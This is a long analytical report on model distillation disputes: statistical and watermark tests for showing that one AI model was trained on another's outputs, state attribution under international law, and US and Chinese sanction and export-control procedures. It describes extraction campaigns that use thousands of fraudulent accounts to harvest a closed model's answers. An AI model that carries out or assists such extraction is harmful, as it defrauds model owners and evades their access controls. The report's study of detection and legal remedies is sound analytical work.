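Alpha can more easily show that a model was trained on M's answers if it watermarked those answers before anyone collected them. A watermark uses a secret key to influence which words a model chooses, ideally too slightly for readers to notice. In the common red-and-green scheme, the key splits the vocabulary into a red half and a green half, with a different split after each short run of words, and the model chooses green words more often than it otherwise would. A student model trained on the answers learns a little of the same preference.

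If half of all words are green and N's word choices don't depend on the key, about half of those choices will be green. If an examiner samples n choices and finds a green share g, the p-value is at most exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²). With 10,000 choices and a green share of 52 percent, this bound is exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) made the mark easier to learn by concentrating it on words to which a small stand-in for the student already gives a high probability. The tests used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students on school maths problems. When the examiner could see only the student's text and the stand-in was a different kind of model, the method detected 55 percent of the distilled students, compared with 24 percent for the older scheme. It flagged none of 100 clean students, though the true false-alarm rate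 could still be as high as about 3 percent. The mark also made the teacher less accurate. The teacher solved 67 percent of the problems at this strength and about 80 percent with a weaker mark, so Alpha would be unlikely to use the stronger mark for all its customers.

The Meta study *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) found that training on watermarked answers pushes a student's weights slightly in a direction specific to the watermark's key. An examiner without access to the weights can estimate that direction by feeding the student's answers to a fixed small model and calculating which way they would push its weights. The examiner then repeats the calculation for the teacher's answers, watermarked with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. If the real key's direction matches the student's most closely, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

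For each of three watermark settings, researchers distilled a 14-billion-parameter teacher into 1,200 students with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, they detected 79 percent of the students with the easiest setting and 45 percent with the hardest, while the previous method detected 29 and 1.3 percent. Most of the students they missed had failed to learn the maths. In a separate experiment with the hardest setting, the test was no better than guessing when 10 percent or less of the training examples carried the watermark. This is a problem for the American agencies' advice to alter answers only when a company suspects distillation, because the company may notice most of the traffic too late to alter the answers.

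These p-values are valid only if Alpha fixed its key before it examined N. If Alpha could choose among thousands of keys afterwards, it would find one that N happened to fit. Alpha should therefore deposit the key with a third party in advance. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, which is too late to help with Kimi K3, released in July.

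### Logs, payments and people

Alpha's logs show the prompts sent from the 20,000 accounts, M's outputs, and the time of each exchange, but not whether the outputs were used to train N. The logs are more convincing if the prompts cover a subject systematically and no ordinary customer would want the results. Alpha produced the logs itself, so a tribunal will want to know how Alpha stored them and whether anyone could have changed them.

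Connecting the accounts to Beta requires other records, such as shared payment cards or network addresses. If Beta went through a reseller, those records may lead only to the reseller. Records from banks and cloud providers might connect the reseller to Beta, if courts in those companies' own countries order them to hand the records over.

Release dates are most useful for ruling out descent, because a model cannot have learned from answers that did not exist yet. Otherwise they can only support a test's result. Rawat and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model from March 2025, resembled DeepSeek-R1 more than its own preview version from November 2024 did. R1 came out between the two, in January 2025, which is consistent with distillation, though the researchers called the finding preliminary.

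State A's intelligence services might have intercepted messages in which Beta's engineers discuss their data. Governments are often unwilling to show such messages in court because that reveals how they got them, and a summary without the originals is much weaker evidence. An insider could be more useful. If a former Beta engineer handed over a training file whose text matched millions of answers in Alpha's logs word for word, State A would hardly need a statistical test. Beta would call the file a forgery, and Alpha would have to show that it had not supplied the answers itself.

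### Beta's other explanations

Even if Beta accepts a positive result, it can offer an innocent explanation. The table lists the explanations each kind of test rules out.

| Evidence | M came from N | Both came from a shared ancestor | N picked up M's answers from the web | N learned from an intermediate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching weights | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
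| Order of M's training data | Ruled out | Ruled out, if Alpha uses only its own stage of training | Untested | Not ruled out |
| Closeness to M's answers | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Watermark with a key used only for M | Ruled out | Ruled out | Unlikely if only a few answers were marked | Not ruled out |

The third row is the weakest, but State A is most likely to need it because Alpha found the false accounts only after the answers had gone out. Rawat and colleagues encountered this weakness with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model. The closest candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model, which, taken literally, would mean that OpenAI had distilled its Chinese rivals' models. But both may have learned from OpenAI's o1, and there was no suitable earlier model to compare with. Later training can also weaken the traces that all these tests look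 for, so a negative result does not clear Beta either.

The logs might help with some of these problems. M's output is partly random, so it would answer the same question a little differently a second time. Alpha could have M answer the false accounts' questions again, using the same version and settings, and test whether N predicts the original answers better than the new ones. If N never trained on the originals, it should predict them no better, on average. If it predicts them better over many thousands of questions, it must have learned from them or from a model that had, and a general resemblance to M would not explain the difference. None of the papers above tried this comparison, so nobody knows how well it would work on a large model. Beta could still say that it bought the answers from a data dealer and did not know where they came from.

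## When a state answers for a private firm's model

Proof that N descends from M only shows what Beta did. International law normally treats a private firm's acts as the firm's own, so State A still has to connect the distillation to State B. It can argue that Beta's conduct counts as State B's conduct, which is called attribution, or that State B breached its own duty by failing to stop Beta. Attribution requires a close tie between the government and the distillation itself. The second argument requires a much looser tie, but it works only if State B had a duty to prevent distillation, and State B may not have had one.

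### Acts that count as the state's own

The International Law Commission's articles list the situations in which someone's conduct counts as a state's, and the Commission's commentary, *State responsibility* (2001), explains the scope of each. A state is not responsible for conduct outside the list unless it has specially agreed to broader responsibility.

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts, armies and provincial governments, down to the most junior official acting in an official capacity. The state is responsible for an organ's conduct even when that conduct is commercial and, under Article 7, even when the organ exceeds its powers or disobeys orders. A state's own law usually settles which bodies are organs, but a state can't avoid responsibility by denying the label to a body that in fact acts as one.

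Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law has given some governmental power. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible when the company uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys trains. Training a language model for sale is much closer to selling tickets than to policing.

Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct the claimant complains about. If State B told Beta to build the best model it could and left the method to Beta, the instruction was lawful. The Commission notes that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the recipient will carry them out unlawfully.

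The same article governs most state-owned companies, which international law presumes to be separate from their owners. When Iran's national oil company seized an American firm's property, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to order it. The tribunal attributed a company's conduct to Iran in other cases, where evidence showed that the government had used its control of the company to get a particular result.

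Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct after the fact if it identifies the conduct and accepts it as its own. Ordinary praise is not enough. In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, apparently without orders. The International Court of Justice treated the occupation as an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and decided to continue it. If a state adopts conduct without qualification, the Commission sees good reason to apply the adoption retroactively.

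Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state to commit a wrong. The helper must know the circumstances and intend to help, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helper did it. The article covers only help to another state, so it doesn't apply to State B's help to Beta. It is easy to misuse in a dispute over models because it can seem to cover a government's help to a company.

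### How much control is enough

Most arguments about private firms eventually concern the word "control" in Article 8. The leading case is the 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice on American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force. According to a former leader of that force, the CIA had also chosen or approved its political leadership. Nicaragua pointed out that each new round of American money came before an offensive. The Court accepted that an offensive might have had to wait for the money, but not that the United States had therefore planned it.

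The Court asked whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect one of its organs, and found too little evidence of this. It then asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which contras killed or kidnapped civilians. It held that even a decisive American role in financing the force, selecting its targets and planning its operations did not prove such control. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, which included giving the contras a CIA manual that recommended "neutralizing" local judges and officials. The Court held that the manual had encouraged unlawful acts, but it did not attribute those acts to the United States.

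In the *Tadić* case of 1999, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this test as too strict. It held that a state need only have "overall control" of an armed group, which means funding and equipping the group and helping to plan and supervise its military operations, but not necessarily directing each one. The Commission pointed out that *Tadić* was about individuals' criminal guilt and whether a war counted as international, not state responsibility.

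The International Court of Justice returned to the issue when Bosnia sued Serbia over the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. The Court kept the effective control test for state responsibility because it thought the overall control test stretched the link between a state and the acts of others almost to breaking point (*Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, International Court of Justice, 2007). It found the massacre to be genocide but did not find enough evidence that the killers had acted under Serbia's direction or control (*International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible for Genocide*, Dworkin, 2007).

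Reviving the overall control test from *Tadić* probably would not help State A, though State B's general influence over Beta is much easier to show than orders about particular accounts. The appeals chamber reserved that test for groups organised like an army. For anyone else, it required specific instructions or public approval afterwards, which is roughly what Articles 8 and 11 require.

### Failing to prevent the harm

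In the Srebrenica case, the Court did find that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, because it had not used its influence over the Bosnian Serbs. Serbia did not have to succeed, but it had to use the means reasonably available to it once it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk. The Court expected more of a state with close political, military and financial links to the killers, so Serbia's money and supplies helped to establish this breach even though they had not been enough to prove control. The Court added that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention and not setting a rule for every duty of prevention.

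Under a more general principle, applied in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, with heavy loss of life. The Court held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and gave no warning. State A would therefore have to show that State B knew about the distillation, and that the distillation violated State A's own rights rather than Alpha's commercial interests.

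In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on their shared river, including one built and run by a Finnish company. A 1975 treaty about the river required Uruguay to inform and notify Argentina before authorising the mills, and to prevent pollution. The Court described the duty to prevent pollution as one of due diligence, or reasonable effort, which meant adopting suitable rules, enforcing them with some vigilance and monitoring private operators. It found that Uruguay had broken the duty to inform and notify, but did not find that it had broken the duty to prevent pollution.

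The Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change made this route even clearer. The Court said that states have a duty to regulate private companies, so the question of attributing private conduct "does not arise". It was answering governments that had argued they were not responsible for those companies' emissions. The wrongful act is the failure to regulate, and a government's own licences and subsidies can be part of it. The Court also called for a stringent standard of diligence because the danger is serious, and quoted an earlier opinion on seabed mining, under which riskier activities require more care.

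That passage, which advocates of AI treaties will want to quote, rests on duties the Court took from the climate treaties, the law of the sea and an established custom against significant environmental harm. Due diligence describes how hard a state must try to meet a duty it already has, and no comparable duty exists for derivatives of AI models.

State A has a few weak alternatives. It could bring a claim under TRIPS, but State B may already give Alpha the legal protection that TRIPS requires. The *Tallinn Manual* applies the *Corfu Channel* principle to cyber operations, but only to those with serious adverse consequences for a right of the other state. Governments disagree about whether even this limited duty is binding. In 2021 the United States told the UN that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general duty of due diligence, a position that would be hard to explain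 if it brought a case against China. State A could also argue that N is dangerous, but that complaint would not depend on where N came from.

### Five ways a state can be involved

A treaty would change this. Suppose State A and State B had agreed, before Beta began, not to make derivatives of each other's controlled models, to prevent anyone on their territory from making them, and to act on each other's reports. How much State A has to prove would then depend on State B's part in the work.

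**A state-owned laboratory.** If the laboratory is part of a ministry, Article 4 applies and State B has broken the treaty directly. If it is a company whose shares the state owns, it is presumed to be separate from the state. According to the Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, owning the shares is not enough to make the state responsible, which depends on how far the company is integrated into the structure of the state. State A would look for evidence that officials ran the laboratory day to day, or that the ministry used its position as owner to order the distillation. State B is in a weak position on prevention, since it can hardly say that it had no means of stopping a company it owned.

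The case for attribution is weakest when the state is only a minority investor in a private firm. A minority shareholder normally cannot give the firm orders, and even a special veto right matters only if the state used it to bring about the distillation. A seat on the board could still bear on whether the state failed to prevent the distillation. If an official represented State B on the board while the managers discussed the false accounts, State B would find it hard to deny that it knew.

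In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The chairmen added that developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". A court applying the *Nicaragua* test would want much more evidence of state control, though the chairmen's claim may be true politically. The contras had received money, equipment and help with planning, and this still did not amount to effective control.

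A grant agreement that required Beta to train on M's outputs would be different, because it would be an instruction. The Chinese policy papers that Reuters reviewed contain no such instruction. Official guidance to private companies is a government's own conduct, so the papers are certainly acts of the Chinese state, but recommending a lawful technique breaks no rule. Under the invented treaty, the computing power would matter more than the money, because a government that owns the machines can refuse to let Beta use them.

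Suppose a private firm, Beta, makes N by extraction from M, and State B's army later adopts N. An army is a state organ, so whatever it does with N is State B's act. If the treaty banned using derivatives as well as making them, State A would not need to attribute any of Beta's conduct to State B. If it banned only making them, State A would have to rely on Article 11 and show that State B had accepted the extraction from M as its own, for instance by announcing that it had been a national project all along. The army's use of N would not be enough, just as an army that buys a truck does not adopt everything the manufacturer did to build it.

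The American worry is mainly about how extracted capabilities are later used. Just Security argued that the strongest reason for government action was to keep these capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which they could reach through China's policy of military-civil fusion (sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces). That is a reason to negotiate a ban on use, which existing law does not contain.

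**Training on servers in a third state.** Suppose State B promised to prevent derivatives on its territory, but Beta made N in a data centre it rents in State C. Whether State B is still liable depends on how the promise is worded. The UN law of the sea convention covers activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", and similar wording would probably cover a company that State B can regulate, wherever the company trains its models.

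State C has duties only if it has joined the treaty or the *Corfu Channel* principle applies. Either way, it could not reasonably inspect every customer's work, but it would have to act after a credible warning from State A. Article 16 would apply if State C knowingly provided its servers for a wrong that State B itself was committing and State C owed the same duty. Even then, the International Court could not decide the claim against State C if it first had to rule on the conduct of State B and State B was not a party to the case. A claim that State C broke its own duty to prevent might avoid this problem, since the Court said in its climate opinion that a claimant can pursue one responsible state without the others.

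### What "likely aware" would prove

In September the American agencies said the Chinese companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as Defense One also reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The table assumes the government was aware and shows what that awareness would prove under each rule.

| Rule | What the claimant must show | Is awareness enough? |
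|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | The developer is a state organ | No, and an organ's acts count even if ministers know nothing |
| Article 5 | The developer was using public powers | No |
| Article 8 | The state instructed, directed or effectively controlled the distillation | No |
| Article 11 | The state accepted the distillation as its own | No |
| Article 16 | The state knowingly helped another state's wrong | No, although knowledge is one of the conditions |
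| *Corfu Channel* | The state knowingly let others use its territory against another state's rights | Only for the knowledge part |
| A treaty duty to prevent | The state did not take reasonable steps | No, but it means the state had reason to act |

So the phrase doesn't help establish attribution. It would help support a claim about prevention, but in the passage Defense One quotes, the agencies mention only breaches of American firms' terms of use, not any duty China had.

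According to CyberScoop, the agencies also made the stronger claim that the scale of the activity was a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Scale is poor evidence of that, because six companies that each found distillation cheap and useful would produce the same traffic without any plan from Beijing. Even if there was a policy, the *Nicaragua* test would require the state to have controlled the particular campaigns.

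China's awareness is easier to establish from the summer of 2026 onwards. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the collection of model outputs with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu, according to AsiaOne. A state that hears an accusation does not necessarily know it is true, but if it has a duty to prevent, the accusation would be enough reason to start making inquiries. The meetings would not help much to show that China knew in time about campaigns that had already finished, such as those DeepSeek allegedly ran up to mid-2025.

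China's best legal reply is that these were commercial acts of private companies and therefore not acts of China. The foreign ministry did not argue this in September. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, attributing the country's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation. The ministry did not address the allegations against any particular company (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A court would not treat Mao's expression of national pride as adopting the companies' conduct under Article 11, because she did not acknowledge any distillation.

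The argument that the company acted privately is a strong defense against attributing its conduct to China. The United States also has an interest in preserving this defense, since American AI companies have government contracts and have scraped foreign websites, and Washington would not want every such act attributed to it. The defense does not answer a claim that China failed to prevent the conduct, because that claim assumes the company was private. China would have to argue that it had no duty to prevent the conduct or that it did enough.

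### State B and Beta

On the facts so far, State A cannot attribute the distillation to State B. Beta is not a state organ, has no public powers and has received no known instructions from State B, which holds only a minority stake. Board minutes or messages showing that State B's investor demanded the extraction would change this, but any such records would be in State B. Without a treaty, State A is left with its TRIPS claim, which depends on how State B's courts treat Alpha.

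Under the invented treaty, State A's best move would be to send State B a detailed report early, with the account records and test results. State B would then have to act, for example by ordering Beta to preserve its training data and questioning the engineers. If it ignored the report, State A would have a good case without having to prove any link between the government and Beta. If it investigated honestly and still failed to stop Beta, it would probably have met its duty, even though anyone could still download N.

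State A would still have to prove that N is derived from M. In the Srebrenica case, the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. By the same reasoning, State B could not have breached a duty to prevent derivatives if N is not one. The promise to act on another party's report would probably be more useful to State A, because State B could break it by doing nothing, whether or not N came from M.

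## Sanctions and export-control proceedings in national law

State A can use its own law to cut Beta off from chips, banks or customers. It does not have to win a case against State B, rely on an international rule or prove that State B was involved. The United States has the most developed laws and procedures for this, and China has built its own. In both countries, the government that makes the accusation usually also decides whether it is true.

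### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The procedure for adding a company to the Commerce Department's Entity List is set out in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security). It has five steps:

1. An agency on the End-User Review Committee sends the chair a proposal. The members are Commerce, which chairs, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. A company like Alpha cannot propose a listing, but it can give its logs to an agency that can.
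2. The committee votes within 30 days of receiving the proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company.
3. An agency that loses the vote can take the matter to a more senior committee, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President.
4. BIS drafts the new entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
5. The company may ask in writing for BIS to remove it. The same agencies vote, but this time they must be unanimous. The company cannot appeal within the department.

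If four agencies vote, listing Beta would take three votes and keeping it listed would take only one. The procedure does not require the committee to warn Beta first or show it the evidence.

The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts use the same phrase, "specific and articulable facts," for what a police officer needs to stop someone in the street, which is less than an arrest requires. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* gives five examples of such activities, including supporting terrorism and obstructing American inspectors. Distillation is not among them, but the examples are illustrative. Now that 4E091, the control-list entry for weights, is gone, a listing over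 a derivative would have to rest on this general test.

Just Security argues that the record on false accounts already appears to meet the test, and it probably does, because Anthropic's account counts and the link it found to senior Moonshot staff are specific enough. The odd dates in the September advisory would weaken the case much less here than in a trial. The committee would not have to decide whether Kimi K3 descends from Claude, because it could treat the mass collection of outputs as the harmful activity.

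### Approved but not listed

A company may remain unlisted even after the committee votes to add it. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the committee voted in 2025 to add DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. In June 2026 it emerged that the Trump administration had held off listing them because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. Collins (2026) noted in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* that the companies had stayed off the list ahead of President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

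The procedure sets a deadline for the committee to vote but none for publishing the listing, so the administration did not obviously break any rule by waiting. The vote has no effect on what American suppliers may sell to DeepSeek until BIS publishes an entry. Even a published listing would not have been a ruling on distillation, because the publicly stated case against the company was about support for China's military and intelligence services.

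No company appears to have been added to the list for distillation since then. The newest additions, in late November, were seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Six are affiliated with the Singapore firm Megaspeed and one is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Although American agencies had accused Alibaba of distillation two months earlier, the stated reason was the risk that the seven would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule includes no statement that any diversion took place. The investigation began in 2024, so the 30-day vote can come at the end of a much longer process.

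A listing would not directly stop a company from distilling models, because it restricts exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS has taken the position that remote use of software is not an export. Zhipu AI has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but the September advisory accuses the company, under its brand name Z.AI, of distilling American models after it was listed.

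Listing hurts a laboratory mainly by restricting its access to hardware. Commerce normally refuses licences for exports to companies listed with a "presumption of denial", and for some listed companies it also requires a licence for chips made abroad with American technology. But a listed company can rent computing power through intermediaries or train in another country. Just Security also cites findings by the risk intelligence company Kharon that listed Chinese companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce wrote a rule extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it for a year in November 2025 under a trade truce with China.

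### The two bills on model extraction

Two bills in Congress would create a procedure specifically for distillation. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, on 15 April. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, comes from two Republican and two Democratic senators.

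They define a "model extraction attack" in nearly the same words. It means extracting the capabilities of an American-owned closed model, without authorisation, in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The extraction must also do at least one of these things:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
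- break terms of service that specifically forbid using the model to train another.

The third covers a distiller that signs up under its own name and pays its bills. The definition depends on purpose, so an agency has to decide why someone was querying the model. Both bills let the agency infer the purpose from all the circumstances, including the volume, pattern or timing of the queries, their concentration on specific capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a correlation with the development of another model.

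If State A had such a law, the volume of queries, the many accounts and the timing of N's release would already count against Beta on three of the four factors. The fourth depends on the subject of the queries. State A would not need a lineage test, because the law would cover extraction for training even if the finished model derives nothing from M. This avoids most of the problems with the statistical evidence, but it also means a finding under either bill would not establish that N is a derivative.

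The circumstances are weaker evidence when the customer is of another kind. A company whose business is testing models also sends huge numbers of systematic questions from many accounts. The last circumstance fits almost any large AI developer, since such developers always have another model in development.

The bills differ more in what happens next.

| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first assessment, within 180 days | State Department | Commerce Department |
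| Whose listing must be considered or made | Attackers identified after the first assessment | Attackers identified in the first assessment or later |
| Entity List | The committee votes on whether to add them | Commerce "shall" add them |
| Freezing their property | The President "may" | The President "shall" |
| How the President can hold back | By not using the power | By certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest |

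The House bill, shown in the second row, has an odd gap. It requires a vote within 210 days of enactment, but only on attackers identified after an assessment that may take 180 days. The six companies in the September advisory could therefore avoid the compulsory vote if the first assessment named them and they were not identified again. The committee could still list them under its ordinary powers.

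Just Security prefers the House's "may" because a President who can delay sanctions, or offer to drop them if the distillation stops, has leverage that a mandatory trigger would remove. The DeepSeek episode shows the weakness of this argument, since the administration already had discretion and took no public action. But "shall" would not guarantee sanctions either, because the waiver in BLADE covers both the listing and the freeze. A President who wanted to protect a summit could still use it, but would have to give Congress written reasons.

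BLADE, as introduced, gives the accused company no notice, no hearing and no procedure for getting off the list. A listed company could presumably send the ordinary written request to the committee, but the committee might decide that it has nothing to reconsider because the statute requires the listing. Both bills also create a public list of attackers and stop the government from publishing a model owner's confidential information there without the owner's permission. This restriction protects Alpha's security methods, but it could leave Beta publicly named on evidence it has never seen.

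The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283 on 22 April, and Just Security reported that it might become part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Neither bill appears to have become law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling on the federal government to pass H.R. 8283 and use the Entity List. A milder House bill had followed in October and would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

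### Freezing property under emergency powers

The President can impose financial sanctions without either bill. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat freeze a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to deal with the company. An existing order on cyber attacks already covers hacking to misappropriate economic resources for commercial advantage. An article in Just Security argues that this order might cover distillation, but favors a new order written for that purpose, with milder steps before a full freeze. For example, the President could forbid American cloud companies to sell training capacity to a listed laboratory, or sanction the resellers who ran the false accounts.

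A full freeze reaches much further than an Entity List entry. Beta may own nothing in State A, but if State A's currency and banks are as important as America's, foreign banks and suppliers will also avoid Beta for fear of being sanctioned themselves. Treasury automatically applies the freeze to any company at least half owned by blocked parties, so a blocked company can't avoid it by setting up a new subsidiary. The freeze also burdens domestic companies. Just Security warns of hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and industry groups have complained about the burden on cloud providers.

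These powers may not cover N's weights. The 1977 act, as Congress later amended it, does not let the President regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Model weights look more like software than like a film or a book, and the government would say so, but no court is known to have decided whether the exception covers them.

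The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 seems to fit the complaint better. It requires the President to identify foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. An identified company faces at least five sanctions from a list of twelve. The word "benefited" could cover Gamma, the firm that distilled N, if Gamma knew where N had come from. However, the act applies only to trade secrets, so State A would again face the question of whether answers sold to customers are secret. Just Security recommends against starting there for that reason.

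### Banning imports

A proceeding under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 comes closest to a trial. Alpha, not the government, would file the complaint with the US International Trade Commission, an independent agency that can bar imports that involve unfair methods of competition. Beta could demand documents, call witnesses and argue its case before an administrative law judge. The process usually takes more than a year.

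The United States can ban imports made with trade secrets that were misappropriated abroad. In *TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011), a Chinese foundry had made railway wheels using an American company's secret process, which it obtained by hiring people who knew it. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Commission, upheld a ban on importing the wheels even though the misappropriation had happened in China.

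Model weights raise a different problem because they can be sent electronically. ClearCorrect, a maker of clear dental braces, had its affiliate in Pakistan design the positions of patients' teeth on a computer and send the files to Texas, where ClearCorrect printed physical models of the teeth. The International Trade Commission treated the files as imported articles. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit held by two votes to one that "articles" means material things, so the Commission has no power over data sent electronically. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law to cover new kinds of trade.

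People download open-weight models, so under *ClearCorrect* the Commission could not stop N at the border. It might be able to exclude a robot or phone that comes with N installed, since those are material things. Alpha would still have to prove misappropriation and show injury to an American industry. Even if Alpha succeeded, anyone could buy the robot without N and download the weights afterwards.

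### What a court will review

A company's chance of overturning a listing depends more on which list it is on than on how good the evidence is.

In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi challenged the Pentagon's decision to designate it a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI and on an award the Chinese government had given its founder. A federal judge in Washington found this evidence far too weak and suspended the designation that March, and the government soon dropped it. In May the same judge suspended the designation of Luokung, a mapping company. Both companies could use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review whether an agency had substantial evidence and adequately explained its decision.

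Congress has exempted Entity List decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The leading case is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Commerce Department had listed a spinning mill in Xinjiang for using forced labour. The mill denied this and argued that the export-control statute did not mention human rights among the grounds for listing. Because the Administrative Procedure Act did not apply, the mill had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear and mandatory prohibition. The court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. It refused to suspend the listing, citing another clause that lets the Secretary of Commerce take any other lawful action needed to carry out the statute, and would not examine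 whether the facts supported the listing.

DeepSeek or Moonshot would face the same problem. If Commerce listed Moonshot for distilling Fable 5, Moonshot could not get a court to weigh the release dates or the logs as the judge weighed Xiaomi's award. It might also struggle to find out what the evidence was. In September 2023, lawyers for YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker, asked for the proposal that led to its listing in December 2022. Two years later, according to WorldECR (2025), a judge ruled that Commerce had not properly justified withholding it.

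Companies on the Pentagon's current military list have done better. In August 2026 the appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the listing of the drone maker DJI. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026), the lower court had been wrong to uphold a finding about DJI's role in China's defence industry on the unclassified record alone. *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026) quotes the appeals court as finding "no publicly stated rationale" for that conclusion. DJI stays on the list while the judge reviews the classified evidence, which may still support the Pentagon.

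The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) is important for an accused AI company. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, complained that the Pentagon had listed it without a hearing. The court held that Hesai had a constitutional right to due process because the listing both damaged its reputation and automatically shut it out of some government contracts. The Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making a final decision. Hesai did not have to prove that its reply would have changed the decision.

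The government had objected that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties by moving assets or concealing ownership. The court accepted that this could justify acting before giving a warning, but only if the government showed why evasion was likely in the particular case. The government might be able to show this in a distillation case, because Beta could use a few weeks' notice to stockpile chips and delete training data.

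It is unclear whether *Hesai* helps a company on the Entity List. The ban on ordinary review does not obviously bar a constitutional claim, but a company that cannot receive American exports loses something different from the right to bid for contracts. American courts have also held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no right to due process. Alibaba might have that right, but a laboratory with no American business probably would not.

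Winning in court may not take a company off a list either. *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that the court left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon reconsiders it. The drug-services company WuXi AppTec, by contrast, obtained an order on 7 August that stops the Pentagon from enforcing its listing during the case.

### China's lists and counter-sanctions

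China can do much the same to Alpha's counterparts in the real dispute. Its commerce ministry created the Unreliable Entity List in September 2020. The ministry can list a foreign company for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. It can also list one for causing serious harm by cutting off normal dealings with a Chinese company or discriminating against one. An American developer that closes the accounts of Chinese-owned customers could fit the second ground, at least as Beijing would read it. A listed company may lose the right to trade with China or invest there, and its staff may lose their visas.

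On paper, the procedure treats the accused slightly better than the American one does. An interagency body led by the commerce ministry can open an investigation, during which the company may make statements and defend itself. The ministry began investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, in September 2024 over an alleged boycott of Xinjiang cotton, and listed it the following February. But the rules let the ministry skip the investigation when it considers the facts clear. A listed company can apply for removal, and the ministry can remove a company that corrects its conduct.

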